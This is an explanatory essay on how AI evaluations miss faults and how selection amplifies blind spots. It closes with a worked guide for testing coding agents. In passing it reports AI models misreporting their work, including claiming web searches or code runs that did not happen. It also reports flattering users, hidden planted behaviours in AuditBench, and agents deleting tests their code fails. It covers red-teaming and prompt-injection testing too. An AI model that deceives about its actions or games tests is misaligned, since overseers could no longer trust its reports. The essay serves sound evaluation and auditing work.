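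Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the offline and A/B test results and released the new version.

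The user trial was poor evidence on this point because thumbs-up ratings helped both to train the model and to judge it. If people tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering model earns more reward in training and also does better in the trial. A larger trial would only have measured the same approval more precisely.

OpenAI already knew about sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Sycophancy tests also existed, and Ren and colleagues had used them to compare models in 2024. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI didn't know how sycophantic this version was, and its only warning, the testers' unease, had no fixed weight in the release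 decision.

The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers, though that is easier to say in hindsight. Testers may also have found harmless updates slightly off, and OpenAI doesn't say how often, so it is hard to know how much weight their warning deserved.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. For some releases, it planned an optional testing phase in which volunteers could comment before launch.

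### Weak groups inside a good average

Sometimes the test set contains the cases that would reveal a fault, but the overall score hides them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this in a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one.

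A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did best on patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed. These patients made up 80 per cent of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set. The model was worse at finding untreated cases, which can be fatal. Selection could easily make this worse. A rival model that detected 2 percentage points more of the cases with drains and 6 points fewer of the others would detect more cases overall, so it would be selected.

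A hip-fracture model had an almost perfect AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1 per cent of all fractures, but it detected 91.1 per cent of cervical fractures, which are breaks in the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13 per cent of the total but about 7 of the 12 fractures that the model missed.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups, two of which rely on people. Experts can list and label the important groups in advance, as the researchers did for hip fractures, but this finds only the groups they think of. An auditor can instead look for a pattern in the model's mistakes, which is how a radiologist noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. This method doesn't require a list, but a rare group may produce too few mistakes for anyone to see a pattern.

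The third way to find a missing test is to have a program sort the images into clusters, then compare the clusters' error rates. On the chest X-rays, 17 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84 per cent in the low-error cluster, so a person looking at both would probably have spotted the difference. On X-rays of arms and legs, clustering failed to separate either of two groups the researchers already knew about. For one of them, images with metal hardware, the proportions were 29 per cent in one cluster and 26 per cent in the other.

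*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that mammography models were more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion (a disturbed pattern of breast tissue), even after adjusting for breast density, race and age.

### Clustering a model's errors

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, compared several automatic methods. They use "blindspot" for a recognisable group of images on which a classifier does much worse than usual, which is narrower than the meaning here, so "weak group" is clearer. The methods mostly follow the same steps:

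1. Turn each test image into a list of numbers, often taken from inside the classifier, so that similar images get similar numbers.
2. Shorten the lists, if the method does this, to make clusters easier to find.
3. Group similar images that the classifier gets wrong, and rank the groups by importance.

A person then looks at each group and tries to say what its images have in common. PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, places the images on a two-dimensional map and clusters them by position and the classifier's confidence. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors.

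Plumb and colleagues measured how much these methods miss by building classifiers whose weak groups they knew completely. They generated simple drawings and trained classifiers to detect whether each contained a square. They mislabelled every training drawing in certain groups, such as those with both a square and a circle. The classifiers learned the wrong answers for those groups and were about 99 per cent accurate on everything else. They made 100 combinations of data and classifier this way, each with one to three weak groups, and then repeated the experiment with real photographs.

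| Method | Weak groups found, drawings (%) | Weak groups found, photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43 | 9 |
| Spotlight | 79 | 14 |
| Domino | 64 | 38 |
| PlaneSpot | 88 | 48 |

The photograph results are worse than they look because the researchers relaxed the standard for them. With drawings, the method's clusters had to cover at least 80 per cent of a weak group, and at least 80 per cent of each cluster had to belong to that group. With photographs, both thresholds were 50 per cent, and the best method still missed about half of the planted groups.

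All the methods found a smaller share of a classifier's weak groups when there were more of them, and most had more trouble with narrowly defined groups. In the experiments with drawings, the researchers tuned each method on 20 extra cases with known answers, which a developer looking for unknown faults does not have.

A cluster of errors can also exaggerate a problem. If a classifier is right on 90 per cent of photographs of zebras with people, a method that returns only the other 10 per cent makes it seem to fail on all such photographs. To find out how often it fails, evaluators need to collect new photographs of zebras with people and test the classifier on those.

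Clustering can only group errors that the tests have recorded. It would not have found the collapsed-lung problem if all the patients in the test set had drains. It also can't find a property that the tests leave out, because without a test there are no errors to cluster.

### Searching language models for new failures

Language models can generate new inputs to look for failures outside the existing tests. *ProEval* (2026) steers a question-writing model towards topics where failures seem likely. GPT-5 failed 18.9 per cent of the reasoning questions generated this way, compared with 5.1 per cent of those generated without guidance. Some of those failures may come from errors in the questions, since the model that writes harder questions can also make mistakes.

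*ProbeLLM* (2026) also searches for failures and then clusters them. Only a small fraction of its clusters overlapped with those from existing benchmarks, which suggests that the benchmarks miss many failures. But its clusters were also much smaller, and splitting the same failures more finely would also increase the number of clusters.

Evaluators can also miss a failure because they run a prompt too few times. If a model fails on a prompt 5 per cent of the time, three attempts will show no failure in 86 per cent of cases. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes using the results of a first round, with only a few runs per prompt, to choose which of the prompts that showed no failures to run again. On a safety benchmark, this method found more hidden failures than spreading the same number of extra runs evenly.

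All of these methods require someone to specify what counts as a failure. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task of finding a problem without being told what it is. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

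Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many fragments of text for the target to continue outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Giving the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, lowered the overall rate to 30.9 per cent, but helped with some behaviours. The agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them. For a bias about animal welfare, the number fell from 60 without the transcripts to 37 with them.

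Success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in about 85 per cent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The overall average implies a rate of about 31 per cent for models that had learned it from example conversations. Nobody knows which training method produces behaviour more like a fault that arises by accident.

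Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for a behaviour whose trigger the auditor doesn't know. They briefly train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour, changing only a small part of its parameters. A model that already behaves this way in some situation should learn it faster than one that does not. In one experiment, ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish five models with planted behaviours from five controls, but this training separated all five pairs.

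The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. When Kane and colleagues trained 5 per cent of the adjustable parameters on examples of this, the model showed the behaviour 64 per cent as strongly as after full training. The figure was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large search had found in the model. The auditor still has to name the behaviour, so the method could have confirmed sycophancy only if someone already suspected it. The researchers have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

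### Rehearsing a release

Realistic use can reveal faults that nobody identified in advance. The bank Nubank tests new versions of its customer service agents on simulated customers before real customers use them. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes, and the simulations have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server setup. But in these simulations, any tool that would change something, such as an account, returns an invented reply, so they don't test delays, stored data or side effects in the bank's real systems.

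In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

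The simulations were good at predicting whether a known misbehaviour would become more or less common. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they got the direction right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The predicted rates were less reliable. One misbehaviour was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as the simulation had predicted, mostly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

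The best evidence on finding faults that nobody has listed also comes from that misbehaviour, "calculator hacking". It first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and concluded that the audit would have caught the problem before release. This evidence is limited to a single case of a fairly common behaviour, tested in hindsight.

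The prediction registered for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more. An audit after the release found none. However, if the audits before and after release have the same weaknesses, both will miss the same faults, and the prediction will seem correct even if it is wrong.

The sample also limits what the method can find. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Old conversations may not include the situations that a new ability creates. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed, and that the company turned these into new tests.

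### Tests that fail silently

A test can also exist, appear to run, and check nothing. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, examined 12 open-source tools that use language models to find security flaws in code. A report with no findings can mean that the code is safe, that the model misjudged it, that the model never saw the flaw, or that a later step discarded the finding. Evron traced 13 points at which flaws disappear in this last way.

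Some causes are ordinary. One tool skips any file whose path contains "log", so it never reads `auth/login.py`, which probably handles passwords. The same tool accepts a finding only if the model's reply begins with "TRUE", and treats a reply in any other format as no vulnerability. Another tool keeps a record of fixed bugs. If a bug comes back, the tool merges the new finding into the old record and leaves it out of the report.

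Evron calls such a loss silent if neither the report nor any documented output file reveals it. Neither a message on the programmer's screen nor a total of seven files instead of eight counts as disclosure. In one demonstration, six tools dropped the same vulnerable file before its code reached their models, and five did so silently. Evron helps maintain two of the 12 tools and examined those most closely. The study shows how flaws get lost but does not estimate how often.

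A selection process that used one of these tools as its security test would give a perfect score to code the tool had skipped. If the tool skips more of some candidates' code than others', the process could favour those candidates.

Attack tests can mislead in a similar way. Some attempts can't be scored, such as when the provider blocks the reply or the call fails. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, report that testing tools routinely record these as failed attacks, and confirmed this in their own evaluation of the widely used tool PyRIT. They argue that successful attacks are more likely to be unscorable, because harmful replies are more likely to be blocked. If so, the tests miss the most serious successes.

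Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attacks on a model and 100 succeed. Every score the scorer gives is correct, but it can't score 40 per cent of the successes. If the tester counts unscorable attempts as failures, the success rate appears to be 6 per cent when it is really 10. A rival model with the same true rate, but with 70 per cent of its successes unscorable, would appear to have a 3 per cent rate. A selection process would choose the rival because it appears safer.

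For a scorer that does make mistakes, Noumi and colleagues give a general formula. A scorer's likelihood ratio is how much more often it reports a success for a real success than for a failure. If u₁ is the share of real successes that it can't score, and u₀ the share of failures, then:

observed likelihood ratio = true likelihood ratio × (1 − u₁) ÷ (1 − u₀)

In the example, the first model's ratio falls by a third (0.6 ÷ 0.9). The formula is sound, but Noumi and colleagues have not measured u₁ and u₀, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. They propose reporting unscorable attempts separately. The tester would then report 60 successes, 810 failures and 130 unscorable attempts, which puts the true rate in a wide range, from 6 to 19 per cent.

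Developers often write checks for the test harness, but these can miss problems too. In *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) built a system for evaluating AI agents that help banks check their financial models. Three early versions of the system passed all their own checks.

| Version | Checks passed | Defects found later | Example |
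|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 of 15 | 3 | The wording of the task hinted at the answer |
| 0.4 | 41 of 41 | 5 | The comparison never ran the program under test, so it always passed |
| 0.6 | 62 of 62 | 1 | Missing or invalid answers did not count as misses |

AI-assisted reviews of the design found all nine defects. The system's own checks found none, and quadrupling the number of checks did not help, because each one covered a problem that someone had already thought of. Running a program known to be faulty would have exposed the comparison that always passed. SusVibes took this precaution with the vulnerable version of each project.

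Ahmadi Achachlouei then rebuilt the defects as 16 mutants, as in mutation testing. The current checks reject all of them, though three passed until checks aimed at them were added. Ahmadi Achachlouei acknowledges that this shows only that the checks would catch the old defects if they returned, and doesn't show that they would catch new ones. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added three reworded hints to the tasks, each passed all 64 current checks.

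### Beyond planted faults

Studies with planted faults have the same limitation. The 58 per cent in *AuditBench* is a success rate for 14 behaviours that the researchers chose, six of which they also used to develop the auditing tools, so it can't be read as the share of all hidden faults that an auditor would find. Planted faults may also be easier to detect than natural ones. The classifiers trained on drawings were almost always wrong on their weak groups, whereas the collapsed-lung model was only somewhat worse on patients without a drain. Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether weak groups planted with false labels differ from those that arise naturally.

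Faults that researchers plant deliberately are still useful for comparing methods and rejecting bad ones. A method that can't find a planted fault is unlikely to find subtler ones. Researchers would need a different kind of evidence to show that a method finds faults nobody has thought of.

Some of the evidence on this question is easy to collect. Plumb and colleagues suggest having people use a method's output to write down where they think a model fails, then testing each suggestion on new images. This needs no answer key and would show how many of the suspected faults are real, but not how many real faults the method missed.

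Measuring how many problems an audit method misses requires waiting until after release. Before release, auditors would make a final list of every problem their method had found. Afterward, people who had not seen the list would look for problems by other means, such as reading user complaints, incident reports and conversations. The method's success rate would be the share of serious problems discovered later that were already on the list. OpenAI's registered prediction for GPT-5.4 comes close to this, but the search after release would need to be independent of the original audit. Measuring the success rate would also take many releases, because each one may produce only one or two new kinds of failure.

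Two independent teams could estimate the number of undiscovered faults earlier by auditing the same model. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same obvious faults and miss the same obscure ones, which is likely if they use similar models as auditors. The method is therefore better at showing that many faults remain than that few do.

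## Designing an evaluation that will be used for selection

Suppose a company runs a hotel-booking website and uses an AI agent to fix bugs and add features. Once a month, a script runs the latest agents on old tasks from the company's code and switches to the one that passes the most functional tests. The team has no other tests, so it can't tell whether the winner writes code that lets strangers read customers' bookings. Security tests would help, but the team also has to decide what else to measure, how to combine the scores and which results to keep out of the selection.

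### From harms to properties

Teams tend to extend a test suite with more of the tests they already know how to write. They are more likely to notice a missing property if they start from possible harms, work back to the property that would prevent each one, and ask whether any current test would detect a failure. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance, is a useful source because it concentrates on risks specific to coding agents. The booking team's list might look like this:

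| Harm | Property that prevents it | Status | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update breaks an old feature | Existing features still work | Tested | Current functional tests |
| A visitor reads another customer's booking | Access checks | Untested | Log in as one customer and request another's booking |
| An attacker runs commands on the server | Safe handling of input | Weakly tested | Send hostile input and check what the program did |
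| A malicious package enters the product | Use of real, up-to-date packages | Untested | Look up each new package in public registries and lists of known flaws |
| A bug report contains hidden instructions | Resistance to prompt injection | Untested | Plant instructions in a report and record the agent's actions |
| The agent deletes a test that its code fails | Leaving tests intact | Weakly tested | Flag deleted tests and loosened checks |
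| A password ends up in a log | Care with secrets | Untested | Plant a fake password and search for it |
| Staff can't maintain the new code | Clear, limited changes | Untested | Ask developers whether they would accept the change |

"Weakly tested" means that a test runs the relevant code but could easily miss a fault. For example, the current tests send a few malformed inputs but check only that the website stays up. If the team is unsure whether a test would catch a fault, it can introduce that fault and run the test, as in mutation testing.

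Some of these tests take little work. A short script can look up packages, which is worth doing because AI tools often suggest packages that don't exist and attackers register malicious ones under those names. The same script can flag deleted tests. Testing access checks takes more work because someone has to write the attacks. The agent that wrote the code shouldn't also write its security tests, since OWASP warns that such tests provide no independent assurance.

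People can list only the harms they think of. A general checklist helps a little, and *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) suggests ISO 25010, the international standard for software quality, which also covers qualities such as reliability and maintainability. But no team has the resources to test everything on a long list. The booking team should probably begin with access checks, where one failure could expose every customer.

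### Construct validity

A property counts as tested only if the test measures it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. A "security" score based only on login attacks has poor construct validity, even if its results are accurate, because it leaves out most of security. Researchers call this omission construct underrepresentation, and it produces the blind spots that matter in selection.

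Benchmark designers often provide little evidence of construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmark papers, 78 per cent defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

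That review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it may miss benchmarks that companies use now. Berndt and colleagues examined nine coding benchmarks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google used to present their newest models in autumn 2026. Eight had enough documentation to analyse, and six of those reported a single main measure, usually the share of tasks passed. Only two stated explicitly what ability they were meant to measure. A single pass rate can still be valid if the tasks cover the intended ability. The researchers say the threats to validity they found do not prove that any benchmark is invalid.

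Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critiques of benchmarks. In one, researchers compared the tasks doctors wanted AI to do with the available medical benchmarks and found no benchmarks for the most urgently requested tasks. Because their review includes only critiques, it is better evidence of the range of problems than of how common they are.

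The booking team can apply this by writing down the claim it wants the scores to support, such as "our developers can accept this agent's changes after a short review". It should then list what the tests leave out. Bean and colleagues recommend both steps, as well as measuring the parts of a broad property separately. Separate measurement takes little extra work, but it leaves the team with several scores instead of one.

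### Choosing the tasks

Public benchmarks save effort, but their tasks may differ from the team's own work. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) compared 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks on three measures: how widely each change spread through the code, how much it added relative to what it removed, and how central the affected code was. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these, even when both were described as testing the same kind of work, such as adding features.

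One suggested approach is for a team to sample its own completed changes and look for public tasks that resemble them. Some changes will have no written request or no tests. The team should keep these on its list as gaps in coverage, because dropping them could make the evaluation easier than the real work. Agents should also receive the same information that developers had. If a benchmark supplies the names of the functions to write, it doesn't test whether an agent can work out which functions are needed.

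*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of coding benchmarks, argues that if the product is a whole system, the benchmark must score all of it. For the booking team, this means running each model with the scaffold, tools and permissions it would have in service. Shayanfar and colleagues have not yet tried their procedure in a company or measured how much work it takes, so its practical benefit is unproven.

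### How many tests

An agent that passes all 30 of the team's access tests may still fail fairly often. If it failed 10 per cent of such tests in the long run, it would have about a 4 per cent chance of passing 30 in a row (0.9³⁰). The usual 95 per cent limit is the failure rate p at which a perfect result on n tests would have a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

A good approximation is p = 3 ÷ n.

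| Tests run, with no failures | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These limits apply to an agent that the team chose before running the tests. Choosing an agent by its test results weakens the evidence. If ten agents all had a true failure rate of 10 per cent and their errors were unrelated, there would be a 35 per cent chance that at least one passed all 30 tests. With 100 agents, the chance would be 99 per cent. The team therefore needs fresh tests to estimate the chosen agent's failure rate.

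The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet. Thirty variations on one attack reveal little about other attacks. Bean and colleagues give the example of exam questions written for students without calculators. These use convenient numbers, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles larger ones.

Comparing agents takes many tests too. If one agent passes 70 per cent of security tests and another passes 55, the standard error of the difference is about 12 points with 30 tests and 7 points with 100. With only 30 tests, the weaker agent can easily score higher. Giving both agents the same tests usually reduces the error somewhat.

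Security tests can be slow. Yu and colleagues report that building programs and running real attacks took most of the running time in their experiments. To save money, a team could run security tests only on the agents with the best functional scores, but this would eliminate a much more secure agent with a slightly lower functional score before anyone tested its security. Running a small set of security tests on every agent, then a larger set on the finalists, would reduce that risk.

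### Combining function and security

Suppose three agents reach the final comparison. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each agent passes the functional tests and the security tests, along with three ways of combining the results.

| Agent | Function | Security | Weighted sum (80% function, 20% security) | Security at least 50? | Worst shortfall from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
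| A | 90 | 40 | 80.0 | No | 60 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 74.0 | Yes | 30 |
| C | 82 | 55 | 76.6 | Yes | 45 |

A has the highest weighted sum. If the team instead requires a security score of at least 50 and then picks the highest functional score, it selects C. If it picks the agent whose weaker score is highest, it selects B. The measurements are the same in all three cases, so the winner depends only on the acceptance rule.

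With the 80/20 weights, one extra point of function makes up for four lost points of security. Changing the weights helps only partly. A wins if function has more than two-thirds of the weight, B wins if it has less, and C never wins, even though neither A nor B beats it on both scores. It is known that weighted sums can miss reasonable compromises.

A threshold excludes agents with very low security scores but gives no credit for security above the minimum. If next month's agent scored 83 for function and 50 for security, it would replace C, and the team would lose five points of security to gain one of function. The team could raise the threshold to the current winner's security score each month, but a lucky score would then set a standard that later, better agents might fail to meet.

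The worst-shortfall rule always rewards improvement in the weaker score, but it can ignore large differences in the other. It ranks an agent scoring 71 on both properties above one scoring 99 for function and 70 for security. It also counts a missing point of function the same as a missing point of security. The team can weight the shortfalls, but it still has to decide how much each property matters. With weights of 70 per cent on function and 30 per cent on security, the rule selects C.

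Yu and colleagues compared similar rules while evolving agent scaffolds, keeping the other parts of their system the same. The table shows pass rates on the 30 SecRepoBench tasks used for selection.

| Acceptance rule | Function (%) | Security (%) | Secure-pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, no selection | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Security threshold | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
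| Smallest worst shortfall | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

The threshold raised security by only 3.3 points, or one task. Yu and colleagues explain that once a scaffold meets the threshold, the rule no longer favours more secure versions, so the search stops improving security.

The advantage of the worst-shortfall rule over the weighted sum is less certain, because a difference of 6.7 points is two tasks out of 30. The rule also needed the separate types of edit and the planning for each task that Harmony Harness uses to reach 76.7 per cent, and without them it reached only 63.3 per cent. Because these tasks guided selection, the comparison doesn't show which rule would do best on new ones. It is stronger evidence against relying on a threshold alone than for any particular alternative.

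All three rules give an untested property a weight of zero, however much the team cares about it.

### Measuring both properties on the same code

Separate scores for function and security don't reveal how often an agent's code is both working and secure. Suppose an agent's code works on 90 of 100 tasks and is secure on 60. If the ten solutions that don't work are all among the 40 insecure ones, 60 solutions are both working and secure. If those ten are all among the secure ones, only 50 are. In general, with all rates in per cent:

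function + security − 100 ≤ joint rate ≤ the lower of the two

(The lower limit is zero if the sum on the left is negative.)

| Agent | Possible joint rate (%) | Possible share of tasks with working but insecure code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 to 40 | 50 to 60 |
| B | 45 to 70 | 5 to 30 |
| C | 37 to 55 | 27 to 45 |

B must have a higher joint rate than A, but the separate scores can't determine whether B or C is better. The team has to run both kinds of test on the same solutions and count how many pass both.

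When Yu and colleagues selected scaffolds only for security, the security pass rate rose from 56.7 to 66.7 per cent and the functional pass rate from 66.7 to 70.0 per cent, but the share of code that was both working and secure stayed at 46.7 per cent.

Measuring the joint rate can also justify accepting a small loss of function. Yu and colleagues compared one of their evolved scaffolds with an ordinary agent on CWEval's short coding tasks. The scaffold's functional pass rate was lower (89.9 per cent against 91.9), but its joint rate was higher (87.4 per cent against 73.1). A rule that rejects every loss of function would have kept the ordinary agent.

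The team shouldn't select on the joint rate alone, because it treats all failures alike. Developers will usually notice code that doesn't work, but code that works and is insecure may be deployed. The separate rates also help whoever is improving an agent see what went wrong.

Some benchmarks apply the same idea to more than two properties. In FrontierCode, described by Berndt and colleagues, each project's maintainers write the criteria for its tasks, such as including good tests and keeping changes within the request. Each criterion contributes to a weighted score, but failing any "blocking" criterion reduces the task's score to zero, so good style can't make up for a fatal flaw. However, one badly written blocking test can reject a good solution.

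### Recording what the team did not test

Testers should report a missing result as "not tested", not as a pass, a failure or a blank, for the same reason that they should report unscorable attacks separately. Shayanfar and colleagues recommend recording failures to start or finish separately from failed tests, which also shows whether the test harness is reliable.

The same label should apply to whole properties. If the team has no tests for prompt injection, the results page should show this beside every agent's score. People will soon stop noticing the label unless it has consequences. For example, the script could switch agents automatically for changes to the website's text, while a named person must approve any agent that reads bug reports from strangers. Adding the label takes almost no work, but these restrictions can delay the use of a better agent.

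### Held-out tests for each property

The team needs some tests that play no part in selection, and it should report their results separately for each property. A single average could hide a ten-point gain in function and a ten-point loss in security.

The evaluation should also separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. For example, if the selection tests include attacks on the search and login pages, one held-out set could contain new attacks on those pages and another could contain attacks on something different, such as file uploads. If the winner does worse on both held-out sets than on the selection tests, selection has probably favoured agents that suit those tests. If it does worse only on file uploads, its defences may be too narrow. Even Harmony Harness kept only about half of its security gain on unfamiliar types of task.

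Holding out tests makes selection less precise. If the team has 120 security tests and holds out 60, the standard error of each agent's selection score rises by about 41 per cent.

The team could also leave one measurable property out of selection, such as whether agents edit files unrelated to the request. Comparing the winner with the losers on this property over several months would give some idea of how selection affects properties that nobody measures. However, one property may not be typical of the rest. The team also gives up selecting for it, so it should choose one whose failures are easy to reverse.

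### A final review outside the selection process

Before a new agent goes into service, people should read a sample of its changes and try to attack the resulting website. They may notice problems the team has no tests for. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks can't yet serve as the main way to assure safety, which supports adding this kind of check.

Reviewers can start with changes that are much larger or smaller than the original developers' versions, though an unusual size isn't a reason to reject a change. Shayanfar and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's passing patches tended to be larger than the developers' on one benchmark and smaller on another. In the second benchmark, comments and documentation made up a third of the developers' code, so a smaller patch wasn't necessarily incomplete.

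The review should be able to block a release, but its results should never become part of the selection score. Otherwise it turns into another test that agents can pass by luck. Suppose reviewers miss a serious fault 20 per cent of the time, and the script offers the next agent after each rejection. If five faulty agents come up in a row, reviewers have a 67 per cent chance of approving at least one. After a rejection, the team should keep its current agent until the next monthly round.

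The team can still use the reviewers' findings, which may be the most useful information it has, to add missing properties to its list and write new tests for them. Those tests should not include the review's own tasks, and the next review should use new tasks. Expert reviewers are expensive, but they need to examine only one agent per round.

### Adding tests after incidents

When an agent causes a problem in service, the team should add a test that would have caught it. But these tests gradually come to reflect the weaknesses of one agent. Pan (2026), in *Your Eval Suite Is Overfit to Your Incumbent Model*, calls such a suite "a catalog of one model's scar tissue". A better model with different weaknesses may score lower on it and never replace the old one.

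The bias can be large. Suppose the current agent and a challenger each fail 10 per cent of 10,000 kinds of task, and their failures are unrelated. The team finds 50 of the current agent's failures, turns them into tests and adjusts its scaffold until the agent passes them all. The current agent now succeeds on 90.5 per cent of all tasks and the challenger on 90 per cent. On the 50 new tests, however, the current agent scores 100 per cent and the challenger about 90, so a difference of half a percentage point looks like about ten points.

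Before the adjustment, the tests would have been biased against the current agent, because it failed all 50 by definition. The team should therefore keep incident tests out of the score it uses to compare agents. They can still serve as minimum requirements where the harm is serious. For example, if an agent once exposed customers' bookings, every later agent should have to pass the test based on that incident. For a fair comparison, the team should also spend some time adjusting the challenger's scaffold, which adds to the cost of each round.

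Each incident can also prompt tests that are less tied to one agent. After a booking leak, the team could write access tests for invoices, messages and saved payment details without first checking which tests the current agent fails. These tests can count towards the comparison.

Pan (2026) raises a different objection in *The Eval Overcrowding Problem*, that a growing suite mostly covers more of what is easy to test. The booking team can check for this by rechecking its table of harms after each round of additions. If the same properties are still untested after 200 new tests, the larger suite has the same blind spots.
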